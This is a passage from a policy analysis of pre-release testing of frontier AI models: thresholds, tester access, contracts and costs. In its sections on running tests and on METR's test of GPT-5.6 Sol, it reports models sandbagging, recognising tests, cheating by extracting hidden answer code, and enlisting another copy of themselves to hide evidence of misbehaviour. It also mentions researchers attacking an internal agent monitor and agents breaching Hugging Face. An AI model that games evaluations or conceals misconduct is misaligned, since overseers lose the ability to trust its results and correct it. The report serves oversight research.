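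The spending condition makes no difference for the leading labs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The condition will matter more as chips get cheaper. If a run of 10²⁶ operations cost $30 million, a university could do one and remain exempt. A developer has to meet both conditions, so one whose models all fall below the computation line is exempt however much it spends.

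Increasingly capable models will fall below that line, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Suppose the amount needed falls threefold a year, so that a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ operations after *t* years. Within a month, another developer could match a model exactly at the 10²⁶ line with about 9 × 10²⁵ operations and stay outside the rules. After about 25 months, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁷ operations and stay below the line too.

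To keep covering models as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today, the regulator would have to lower the compute threshold to 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three.

Threefold is a cautious assumption. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates gains of about that size in the efficiency of running models, but the gains in training may be larger. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year for training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its higher figure by looking only at the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute.

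| Yearly fall in computation needed | Line needed after one year | Line needed after two years | Time until a developer can match a 10²⁷ model below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 12 months |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

The range is wide because researchers often don't know how much computation a model used, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can measure a long trend. It is also unclear how much small developers would benefit from the gains. Some improvements seem to help mainly in very large training runs, which would favour the leaders. But small developers can use distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about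 3% of the training computation.

ARI accepts that computation is an imperfect stand-in for capability, and wants the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability, with CAISI's help. The FRONTIER Act requires a review every two years, but the regulator could only raise the threshold. Raising it would help as cheaper chips let more companies cross 10²⁶ even if they are far behind the leaders. But if the computation needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, the threshold would have to be lowered a hundredfold after two years, and only Congress could do that. The 2025 Senate bill for testing by the Department of Energy has a similar weakness. Biometric Update reports that any new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself, which seems better for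 a number that may be out of date within a year.

### Benchmark scores, fixed or relative

Under Hassabis's plan, a model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on a set of benchmarks, which the standards body would update regularly. This avoids the drift just described, since the plan would cover any model that reached those scores, however little computation it used. A fixed score has the opposite problem, because more developers reach it every year.

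The research group Epoch AI, for example, combines many benchmarks into one index. According to its *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. If the standards body had set a fixed threshold of 160 that month, the rule would at first have covered mainly the leading labs. But Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models released since January 2026 trailed the closed frontier by only four months on average, or 8 points. If that gap held, an open-weight model would cross the threshold within months, and anyone who downloaded and adapted it would then have a model above 160. Within a few years, the threshold might cover start-ups and university groups whose models were ordinary by the standards of the day.

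A relative line, set for example five points below the leader, would have been 161 in September and would rise whenever a new model took the lead. Models eight points behind the leader would always be exempt, which protects small developers. But a model does not become less dangerous because someone else has built a better one. After a year of rapid progress, the exempt models could be more capable than models that needed a test the year before.

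How risky it is to exempt models behind the frontier depends on the danger. With hacking, the leaders' head start gives defenders time to fix flaws before weaker models catch up. It helps much less against biological weapons, because a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a software patch. Hassabis's wording suggests a relative threshold, since he would exempt anything behind the frontier. A safer design would use a relative threshold to decide which models go through the full programme, and apply a fixed threshold for specific dangerous abilities to every model.

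The choice of benchmarks also affects whose models must be tested. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. A body that relied on public benchmarks might cover open-weight developers several months earlier than one that relied on private benchmarks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous ability triggers regulation, companies have a reason not to look for it. A developer also learns its model's score only after paying for most of the training, which is hard on a small company that had not budgeted for a test.

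### A line that developers cannot see

The White House order of June 2026 goes further and measures the danger itself, at least for hacking. The National Security Agency keeps both the benchmark and the threshold secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that this secrecy is meant to stop adversaries from using the benchmark to work out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that smaller companies and academics cannot know what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently.

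Developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies for designation, which is easier for a company that already has people in Washington. The agency can also designate a model without the developer's agreement and need not share its assessment (Breaking Defense, 2026). Developers can then choose whether to give the government access to the model.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests a compromise modeled on export control. For decades the government has published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that trigger a review, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish a threshold of computation or capability for AI. If officials set the public threshold somewhat below the secret one, developers would know when to come forward, though a few reviews would be unnecessary.

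| Rule | Computation | Other measure | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None needed | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | State legislature |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10²⁶ | Revenue and spending for the higher tiers | New Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only |
| ARI | 10²⁶ | $100 million a year on training | Regulator |
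| Hassabis's plan | None | Benchmark scores | Standards body |
| Executive order of June 2026 | None | Classified hacking test | Director of the National Security Agency |

### Open-weight and foreign models

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

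The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier.

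AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer network tests and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The estimate covers only hacking and does not show how soon open models will match the large jump that Claude Mythos made in April. A later joint assessment by AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, also trailed the leading American closed models.

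A gap of this size makes it risky to set the testing threshold solely by how far a model trails the leaders. A scheme that exempted every model more than three months behind would have exempted GLM-5.2, whose developer cannot monitor what people do with their copies. Safeguards on open-weight models offer little protection, since people who have the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse. This is a good reason to set a lower threshold for open-weight models, or at least to give them no special exemption. The EU exempts some open-source models from certain duties, but not those with systemic risk, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing the weights of an existing model can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report.

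The United States seems to be taking the opposite approach. Semafor's *View* cites a Politico report that federal vetting will cover only the top models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones. But a low price is poor evidence of low ability. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models always solved cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 each with Opus 4.6.

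Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so exempting foreign models would leave much of the risk from open-weight models unaddressed. It would also disadvantage American developers, who would have to wait for tests while foreign competitors released freely. Hassabis would apply the same rules to models from every country. A US law that did so could stop companies from selling or hosting an untested foreign model in the United States, but it could not stop people from downloading one from a server abroad.

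Capability tests have an advantage with foreign models because a tester can run any model it can download but cannot check a foreign company's computing records. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same tasks as GLM-5.2 once Kimi K3's developer had published the weights. Testing at that point is too late to prevent the release, but defenders can learn from the results how much time they have.

### Modified models and models kept inside a company

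Thousands of companies adapt models that someone else trained, and testing every version would be pointless. In the EU, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the company cannot estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The original developer generally stays responsible for the model it supplied.

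California adds the computation used in a model's original training to that used in later changes, which leaves a gap when different companies do each. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another improves it with 2 × 10²⁵ more. The total exceeds 10²⁶, so the result counts as a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computation on the model, and neither company meets that definition. Read literally, the law would cover the model but put no duty on anyone. The second company would also be below the EU's one-third mark.

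The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how the change affects safety, because someone can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. The best protection is to test the original open-weight model as an attacker would use it, with its safeguards removed and some extra training in the dangerous skill. Later developers would then need their own test only if they had made the model substantially more capable.

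A pre-release test can miss models that a company uses only internally, because they are not released. California requires a public report when a developer makes a new model available to others. For internal use, large developers instead send summaries of their risk assessments to the state, normally every three months. ARI would count internal use as deployment, which seems right given the breach of Hugging Face.

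For internal models, a threshold based on training computation works better than one based on benchmark scores. Outsiders may not know that an internal model exists, so a benchmark threshold depends on the developer to test the model and report the score. With a computation threshold, the developer can register the model when training begins, and it can be tested before staff connect it to the company's systems or use it to write code.

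### Start-ups and universities

The case for exempting small developers is strong as long as they are well behind the frontier. A model weaker than one already on sale usually adds little danger, though this is less true if its weights are open. Testing costs also take a larger share of a small developer's budget. A tester with few specialists should have them work on the models most likely to cause harm. Universities do much of the independent research on AI safety, and a test before every experimental release would slow that research down.

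An exemption based on size would exempt a dangerous model from testing if a small developer built it. California's legislature wrote the law partly to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it recognised that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. That could happen within a year or two if training costs keep falling as fast as Epoch AI estimates. A small company may also have weaker security than a large lab, which would make its model easier to steal.

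It makes more sense to exempt models that are unlikely to be dangerous, whoever built them. Developers could run a short standard test on every model trained with more than a fairly low amount of computation, and a similar check on models made by distillation or by modifying a capable open-weight model. Only models that scored highly on a dangerous ability would need the full test, though the largest companies would also undergo regular audits whatever their latest model scored. A university would then rarely need the full test, but might need help paying for it when it did.

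## Carrying out a test before release

When a developer expects a new model to cross the coverage threshold, it tells the tester, and the two agree on which version to examine. An early version gives the tester more time, but further training may change what the model can do. Results from the final version apply directly to the product, but by then the launch may be only days away. A reasonable compromise is to start with a late version and repeat the most important tests on the final one. The tester should also run its own short screening test to confirm that the model is covered, because a developer that wants to avoid the full programme has a reason to report a low figure for computation or a low score.

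### The contract

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the agreement between tester and developer cover access, the handling of confidential information, the tester's independence and legal protection. Testers need legal protection because their job includes attacking the model's safeguards. Without that protection, researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

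Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. METR's *Updates* reports that in 2026 attackers stole a key to some public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The labs also fear that testers working inside one company will carry its ideas to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that two remedies were under discussion in October 2026. Lab employees would watch the testers at work, and no tester could work inside two labs at once. Watching the testers could show the developer how the tests work, and limiting testers to one lab at a time would be hard to sustain while so few people can do the job.

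That shortage also makes conflicts of interest hard to avoid, since many of the experts have worked for a lab or own shares in one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they examine, but recent employees could still do narrow technical jobs under someone else's lead. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but does accept free use of models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

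The right to publish has caused the most trouble. Amodei promised in September that outside evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting the right to approve the full text of reports.

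Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic set out on 15 October. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. The third tier adds access close to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in this tier, and six of its staff have company laptops and office space.

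The first tier is the weak point. A new tester has to build a reputation for independence and can hardly do that with reports the developer has approved. SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, is in this tier. Anthropic will consider giving it more access after its current review, which gives SecureBio a reason to be lenient, however honest it is.

The main published norm for such contracts is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations. METR's staff helped to write it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). As Brundage and colleagues describe it, the tester's pay must not depend on the result, and the tester chooses its own methods and criteria for success. It must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Readers should also learn who did the test, what it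 covered, and what limits the developer placed on access and publication. These disclosures let readers see when a contract is restrictive, although AEF-1 can't force a developer to grant access.

### What the tester can see

In the simplest form of access, the tester sends requests and reads the answers through the ordinary interface, as a customer would. This poses little security risk and shows how the product behaves. To measure what the model could do if it did not refuse, the tester also needs a version without safeguards.

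Testers also benefit from access to the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. They can then see whether a model found the answer key instead of solving the problem, or noticed that it was being tested. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. METR warned that its set-up for testing OpenAI's o3 in 2025 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, cites this warning as evidence that restricted access limits what testers can detect.

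With deeper access, testers can examine the model's internal calculations or train it further. Internal documents such as incident reports and risk assessments show how the developer has used the model and what has gone wrong. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and published a review of it in March 2026.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on an audit's time, access and method. Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, so an audit at a high AAL could still find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

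| Level | Time | Typical access | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Ordinary interface to several versions, visible reasoning, some safeguards switched off, a little internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, safety documents, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
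| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, any staff member or decision, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 only AAL-1 was in use. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI and wanted the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, with heavy investment.

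Hassabis's proposal and the June executive order both allow up to 30 days for testing before release, which is enough for AAL-1 but far too short for AAL-2. A tester could work within this limit by studying the company all year and using the last month only for what is new in the model. METR's arrangement with Anthropic makes this possible, although it excludes the model's architecture and so doesn't provide the full access in AAL-3.

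### Running the tests

Even with good access, a tester has to choose which tests to run. The French government's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited time to start from the decision the results are meant to inform, according to a summary by AISI. In a 30-day test before release, that means dropping any test whose result could not change the terms of the release.

A good programme needs the tester both to repeat some of the developer's own tests and to run new ones. Repeating tests shows whether the developer reported its results honestly, but it doesn't reveal problems those tests missed. New tests can reveal them, though they take longer to prepare.

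Hacking is the easiest area to score, because a program can check whether the model broke into a simulated network. For biological weapons, testers cannot let anyone carry out the real task, so they rely on partial substitutes, such as the steps at which attackers usually fail. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommends that microbiologists, virologists and others with hands-on laboratory experience judge the results, because they can recognise an answer that reads well but would fail in practice. The Forum also wants testers to measure marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. This is sensible, but a new model will look harmless by this measure if equally dangerous ones are already on sale.

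To check for loss of control, testers give the model long tasks and watch how it behaves when it gets stuck. They can also test the company's defences. In 2026, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

In every area the tester must try to get the model's best performance, a process researchers call elicitation. The model may need better instructions, software tools, more time to reason or several attempts. Suppose the model completes an attack in 10% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An attacker who can tell when an attack has worked will keep trying, so a score based on single attempts greatly understates the danger. A tester with only a few days may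 miss a dangerous ability.

Scores can also be too high if the model saw the questions in training. Held-out tests are meant to prevent this, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to record the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the tester's questions need as much protection as the developer's model. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on the questions without consent. Testers can also put distinctive text in the test files and later check whether a new model has learned it.

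A secure computing environment could protect both sides. Anthropic and AISI have tried one, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Testers can make the tasks more realistic, read the model's reasoning and compare the results with records of ordinary use. None of these methods is conclusive, since a model could also learn to omit from its written reasoning any sign that it has recognised a test.

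### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) ran into several of these problems when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It published its summary on 26 June, the day the limited preview began. METR had access to both the final version of the model and a version without safeguards, as well as to the model's reasoning. OpenAI also answered questions about risks inside the company. This is roughly AAL-1. The summary does not give the length of the test, which makes it harder to judge how thorough METR could be.

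METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of software task at which it estimates a model would succeed half the time. To estimate this, METR gives the model tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a skilled person. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

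The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures, as METR usually does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

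Its experts therefore had to rely instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. They concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. They did not believe it could fully automate AI research, or that it reached the "critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's risk framework. Their judgement seems reasonable, but it relied partly on evidence from the company being tested.

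METR focused on what the model could do, and did less to test whether it would pursue aims of its own. OpenAI shared incidents with METR, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents. It would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer problems, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary tests before release cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

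Under the contract, OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve the summary. METR understood informally that the reviewers would look only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the test as formal oversight.

### The developer's check

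Developers should see a draft of the report, because testers make mistakes. For example, a model may fail a task because the tester set up its tools badly, and the developer's engineers are most likely to notice. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct facts and add evidence at fixed points, record its objections and send unresolved disputes to arbitration.

A developer's check for errors can easily turn into editing. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a summary of Reuters' reporting, describes how OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face breach and removed non-public information. The researchers maintained that the main conclusions remained, but emphasis matters in a report that most people will only skim. It would be safer for the developer to submit written comments and for the tester to make every change itself.

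### The decision and the deadline

Someone then has to decide how the results affect the release. Besides releasing or withholding the model, the options include adding safeguards or starting with a small group of customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Whoever makes the decision, the tester should write down before the test which results would call for which response. This would help avoid another dispute like the one over Fable 5 and make it harder for the developer to explain away a bad score.

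OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would make testing by CAISI compulsory once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model's release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its own response. If CAISI missed the legal deadline for testing because it lacked people or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, objects that such a gate is limited by the tester's staffing. The requirement would be weakest when CAISI was overloaded, and a model could go on sale for that reason.

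A tester could quickly run out of capacity. Suppose it has two teams, each of which takes four weeks to test a model. It can complete at most 26 tests a year. If five developers each release eight covered models a year, 14 of the 40 would go untested. Even if the tester had enough capacity over the year, three launches in the same month would leave one model untested, and rival labs often launch close together.

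More money might not fix this soon. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, still had trouble hiring enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

There is still a good case for a deadline. Without one, a slow tester can block a release without giving a reason, and an official who dislikes a company can leave its model until last. A small developer may run out of money while it waits. Delay also deprives the public of a useful model, for example one that helps people repair software. OpenAI wants to protect what it calls iterative deployment, in which a company releases improvements gradually and learns from how people use them. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to avoid giving a single government censor control over releases.

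If the tester misses the deadline, Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic release. The testing period should also start only when the tester has all the access it was promised, and pause whenever the tester is waiting for something the developer owes it. Under OpenAI's rule as written, a developer could gain by being a week late in handing over the version without safeguards.

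One extension of perhaps two weeks would be enough for most models. Automatic release after that is tolerable if the developer can still withdraw or restrict the model. It is much harder to justify for an open-weight model, or for one that scored highly on a dangerous ability in the first few days of testing. In those cases, a public official should have to decide whether to allow release by a fixed date and give written reasons.

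### Publishing the results and testing again

Publishing as much as possible lets other experts check the work. But a detailed account of a biological test could help an attacker, and published questions soon end up in training data. AISI reports that the Canadian AI Safety Institute therefore favours openness about a test's purpose and methods, except for sensitive biological and hacking material. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also recommends stating which kind of user a test represents. A model that is safe with ordinary customers may not be safe with a skilled attacker.

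Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. If the company writes the summary, the auditor should confirm that it is fair.

The terms for METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, were a compromise. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control, according to METR. These terms are better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a company could still withhold the evidence behind an unwelcome conclusion, and readers would have to take that conclusion on trust. A tester should also announce each test when it begins, so that people will know a report is missing if the developer blocks it.

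Test results go out of date quickly because a developer can change a model's instructions, tools or safeguards after release, and any of these changes may make it more dangerous. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to specify the version and settings it applies to, and to lapse when something important changes. Nobody has yet agreed on how large a change must be for a finding to lapse. Retesting after every update would overwhelm the testers, but with a fixed schedule, a major change made just after one test would go untested until the next.

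Developers already use comparisons with earlier models to decide how much testing a new model needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, relied partly on the finding that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. This saves effort, but a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one dangerous task, so the comparison has to cover each risk separately.

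The tester should also compare each update with the last version that went through a full test, rather than with the previous update. If each update improves a dangerous skill by 4%, no single update looks important, but after five of them the skill has improved by about 22%.

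## Working out what a test costs

A thorough test before release probably costs the tester and the developer a combined $360,000 to $2.7 million, and most of that pays for staff. Computing costs get more attention because researchers publish them. Figures for staff time and secure facilities are scarce, so any budget has to combine a few published numbers with many assumptions.

Most of the costs are fixed, meaning they are about the same whoever built the model. An engineer needs as long to prepare a simulated network for a start-up's model as for Google's, and a biologist has as many answers to read. Computing is the main exception, because some models are much cheaper to run than others. The cost of delay also depends on what the developer earns or spends while it waits.

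### Computing

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) published the best-known public figures on testing costs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models through nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, with each model acting as an agent that could use tools. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, which is less than $2 per attempt and about $4,400 per model. None of the benchmarks covered hacking or biological weapons, so these figures are for general capability testing rather than safety testing.

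Testing costs reported in 2026 vary widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 for running one agent on eight benchmarks. In *EarlyEval* (2026), running the most expensive model tested once through a single benchmark of software faults involving images cost more than $2,200. One pass of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

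Running a test once gives little information about reliability, and repeating it multiplies the cost. Running PaperBench eight times would cost more than $75,000 for one agent, and running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

Higher spending does not always buy a better measurement. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, one set-up cost $2,828 and answered 28.5% correctly, while another cost $1,686 and answered 57.6% correctly. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) also found that people who publish such costs count them inconsistently, so the figures give only a rough idea of cost.

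Published bills are also a poor guide to the cost of safety testing because most testers limit how many tokens (pieces of words) a model may process on each task. With a low limit, they may miss the ability they are looking for. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the institute's short hacking tasks could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more. With fewer than 30 million, no model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert 20 hours. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest hacking task the best models could reliably complete rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

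*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.7's list prices per million tokens as $5 for new input, $25 for output and $0.50 for text the system had recently processed and stored. Agents mostly reread stored text, so $2 per million tokens is a plausible average. At that rate, one attempt that uses 50 million tokens costs $100.

Testers' accounts often leave out part of this cost. Developers give METR large numbers of free tokens, so its budget understates the value of the computing it uses. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant in July 2026 for the organization's computing budget, which gives some idea of what an independent evaluator needs if it pays for its own computing.

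Attacking a model's safeguards can cost far more than running benchmarks. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $1.50 per chip-hour, the search cost about $1 million. An outside tester is unlikely to match this effort and would do better to check the developer's results and try different attacks.

### People, laboratories and comparison groups

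The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year (about $6,700 a week), including a salary of $195,200. A private tester competing with the labs for the same people would probably pay more.

A short inquiry can be cheap. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Their time would have cost about $25,000 at the government rate. But they had agreed in advance to only seven questions and could not query the main model involved.

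Goyal and colleagues also examined whether an auditor can make up for limited access by using more queries and computing. They trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied the networks' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the target model they could see. Extra queries and computing helped more than deeper access when the audit measured whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the answer to one question as the answer to another.

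A developer that withholds access to its model may make some tests more expensive and others impossible. The experiments used small classifiers and four mid-sized language models, so the extra spending needed to make up for limited access will probably differ for a frontier model.

Laboratory studies are among the most expensive items with a published price. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading AI models. Participants worked alone on tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within chance.

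According to METR (2026), the study cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. METR points out that most of the cost is fixed, because once the participants are there, giving them another model is straightforward.

Multiple-choice tests are not necessarily cheaper to create. METR puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, at $2.9 million and that of a similar set on virology at an estimated $0.4 million. These tests can be rerun on each new model, but models now outperform experts on most of them, so the scores are less useful for ruling out danger.

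A laboratory trial takes too long to fit into a 30-day test. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. METR suggests running trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. Periodic trials work for models that a company can later restrict, but not for open-weight models.

The human comparison groups used in tests of software and research skills have no public price. METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks, used 71 attempts by experts, of up to eight hours each. At an assumed $100 an hour, the experts' time would have cost up to $57,000, excluding recruitment and the chips they used.

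Longer tasks will make this much more expensive. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind its original time horizon took human contractors eight hours or less, and that even the expanded set is nearly too easy for the best models. Paying three experts to attempt each of 50 eight-hour tasks would take 1,200 hours, or $120,000 at the same rate. If each task took 40 hours, the cost would be $600,000.

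There are also no public figures for the cost of the secure facility where a tester keeps dangerous biological questions and a version of the model without safeguards. Nor are there any for the time the developer's staff spend preparing that version, fixing broken connections, answering questions and checking the draft report.

### What testing bodies spend

Another way to estimate the cost of a test is to divide a testing body's budget by the number of tests it has done. The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from a government technology fund. The available figures predate CAISI's renaming as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which had happened by November 2026, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

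CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May 2026, about 20 months after its first agreements with developers. At $10 million to $15 million a year, that comes to roughly $420,000 to $625,000 per evaluation. The true average is lower, because the office also writes standards and does research. The count also includes assessments of models already on sale, which may have been much smaller jobs than tests before release.

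The same calculation for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives £4.4 million per model, around ten times the American figure. AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it had tested more than 30 models after two years of work. The calculation assumes that its budget was the same in both years. The higher figure mainly reflects AISI's other work, which includes funding outside researchers and studying how to control AI systems.

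METR's accounts don't show what a test costs either. METR spent $8.2 million in one year, according to Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, but much of its work is research on how to test, and the free tokens it receives do not appear as spending.

Estimates of what CAISI needs have grown quickly. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would provide $20 million a year, while its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the right figure is closer to $100 million. The Institute for Progress estimates $26 million for a limited office and $84 million for one that could do everything the administration has asked. No budget for SAFA was public by early December 2026.

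### A budget for one test

The budget below is for a test of hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The test is roughly as deep as METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol in the low case, and a good deal deeper in the high case. The weeks include preparation and writing the report. A tester could reasonably choose different staffing, which would change the total more than anything else.

| Item | Low | High | Sourced | Assumed |
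|---|---|---|---|---|
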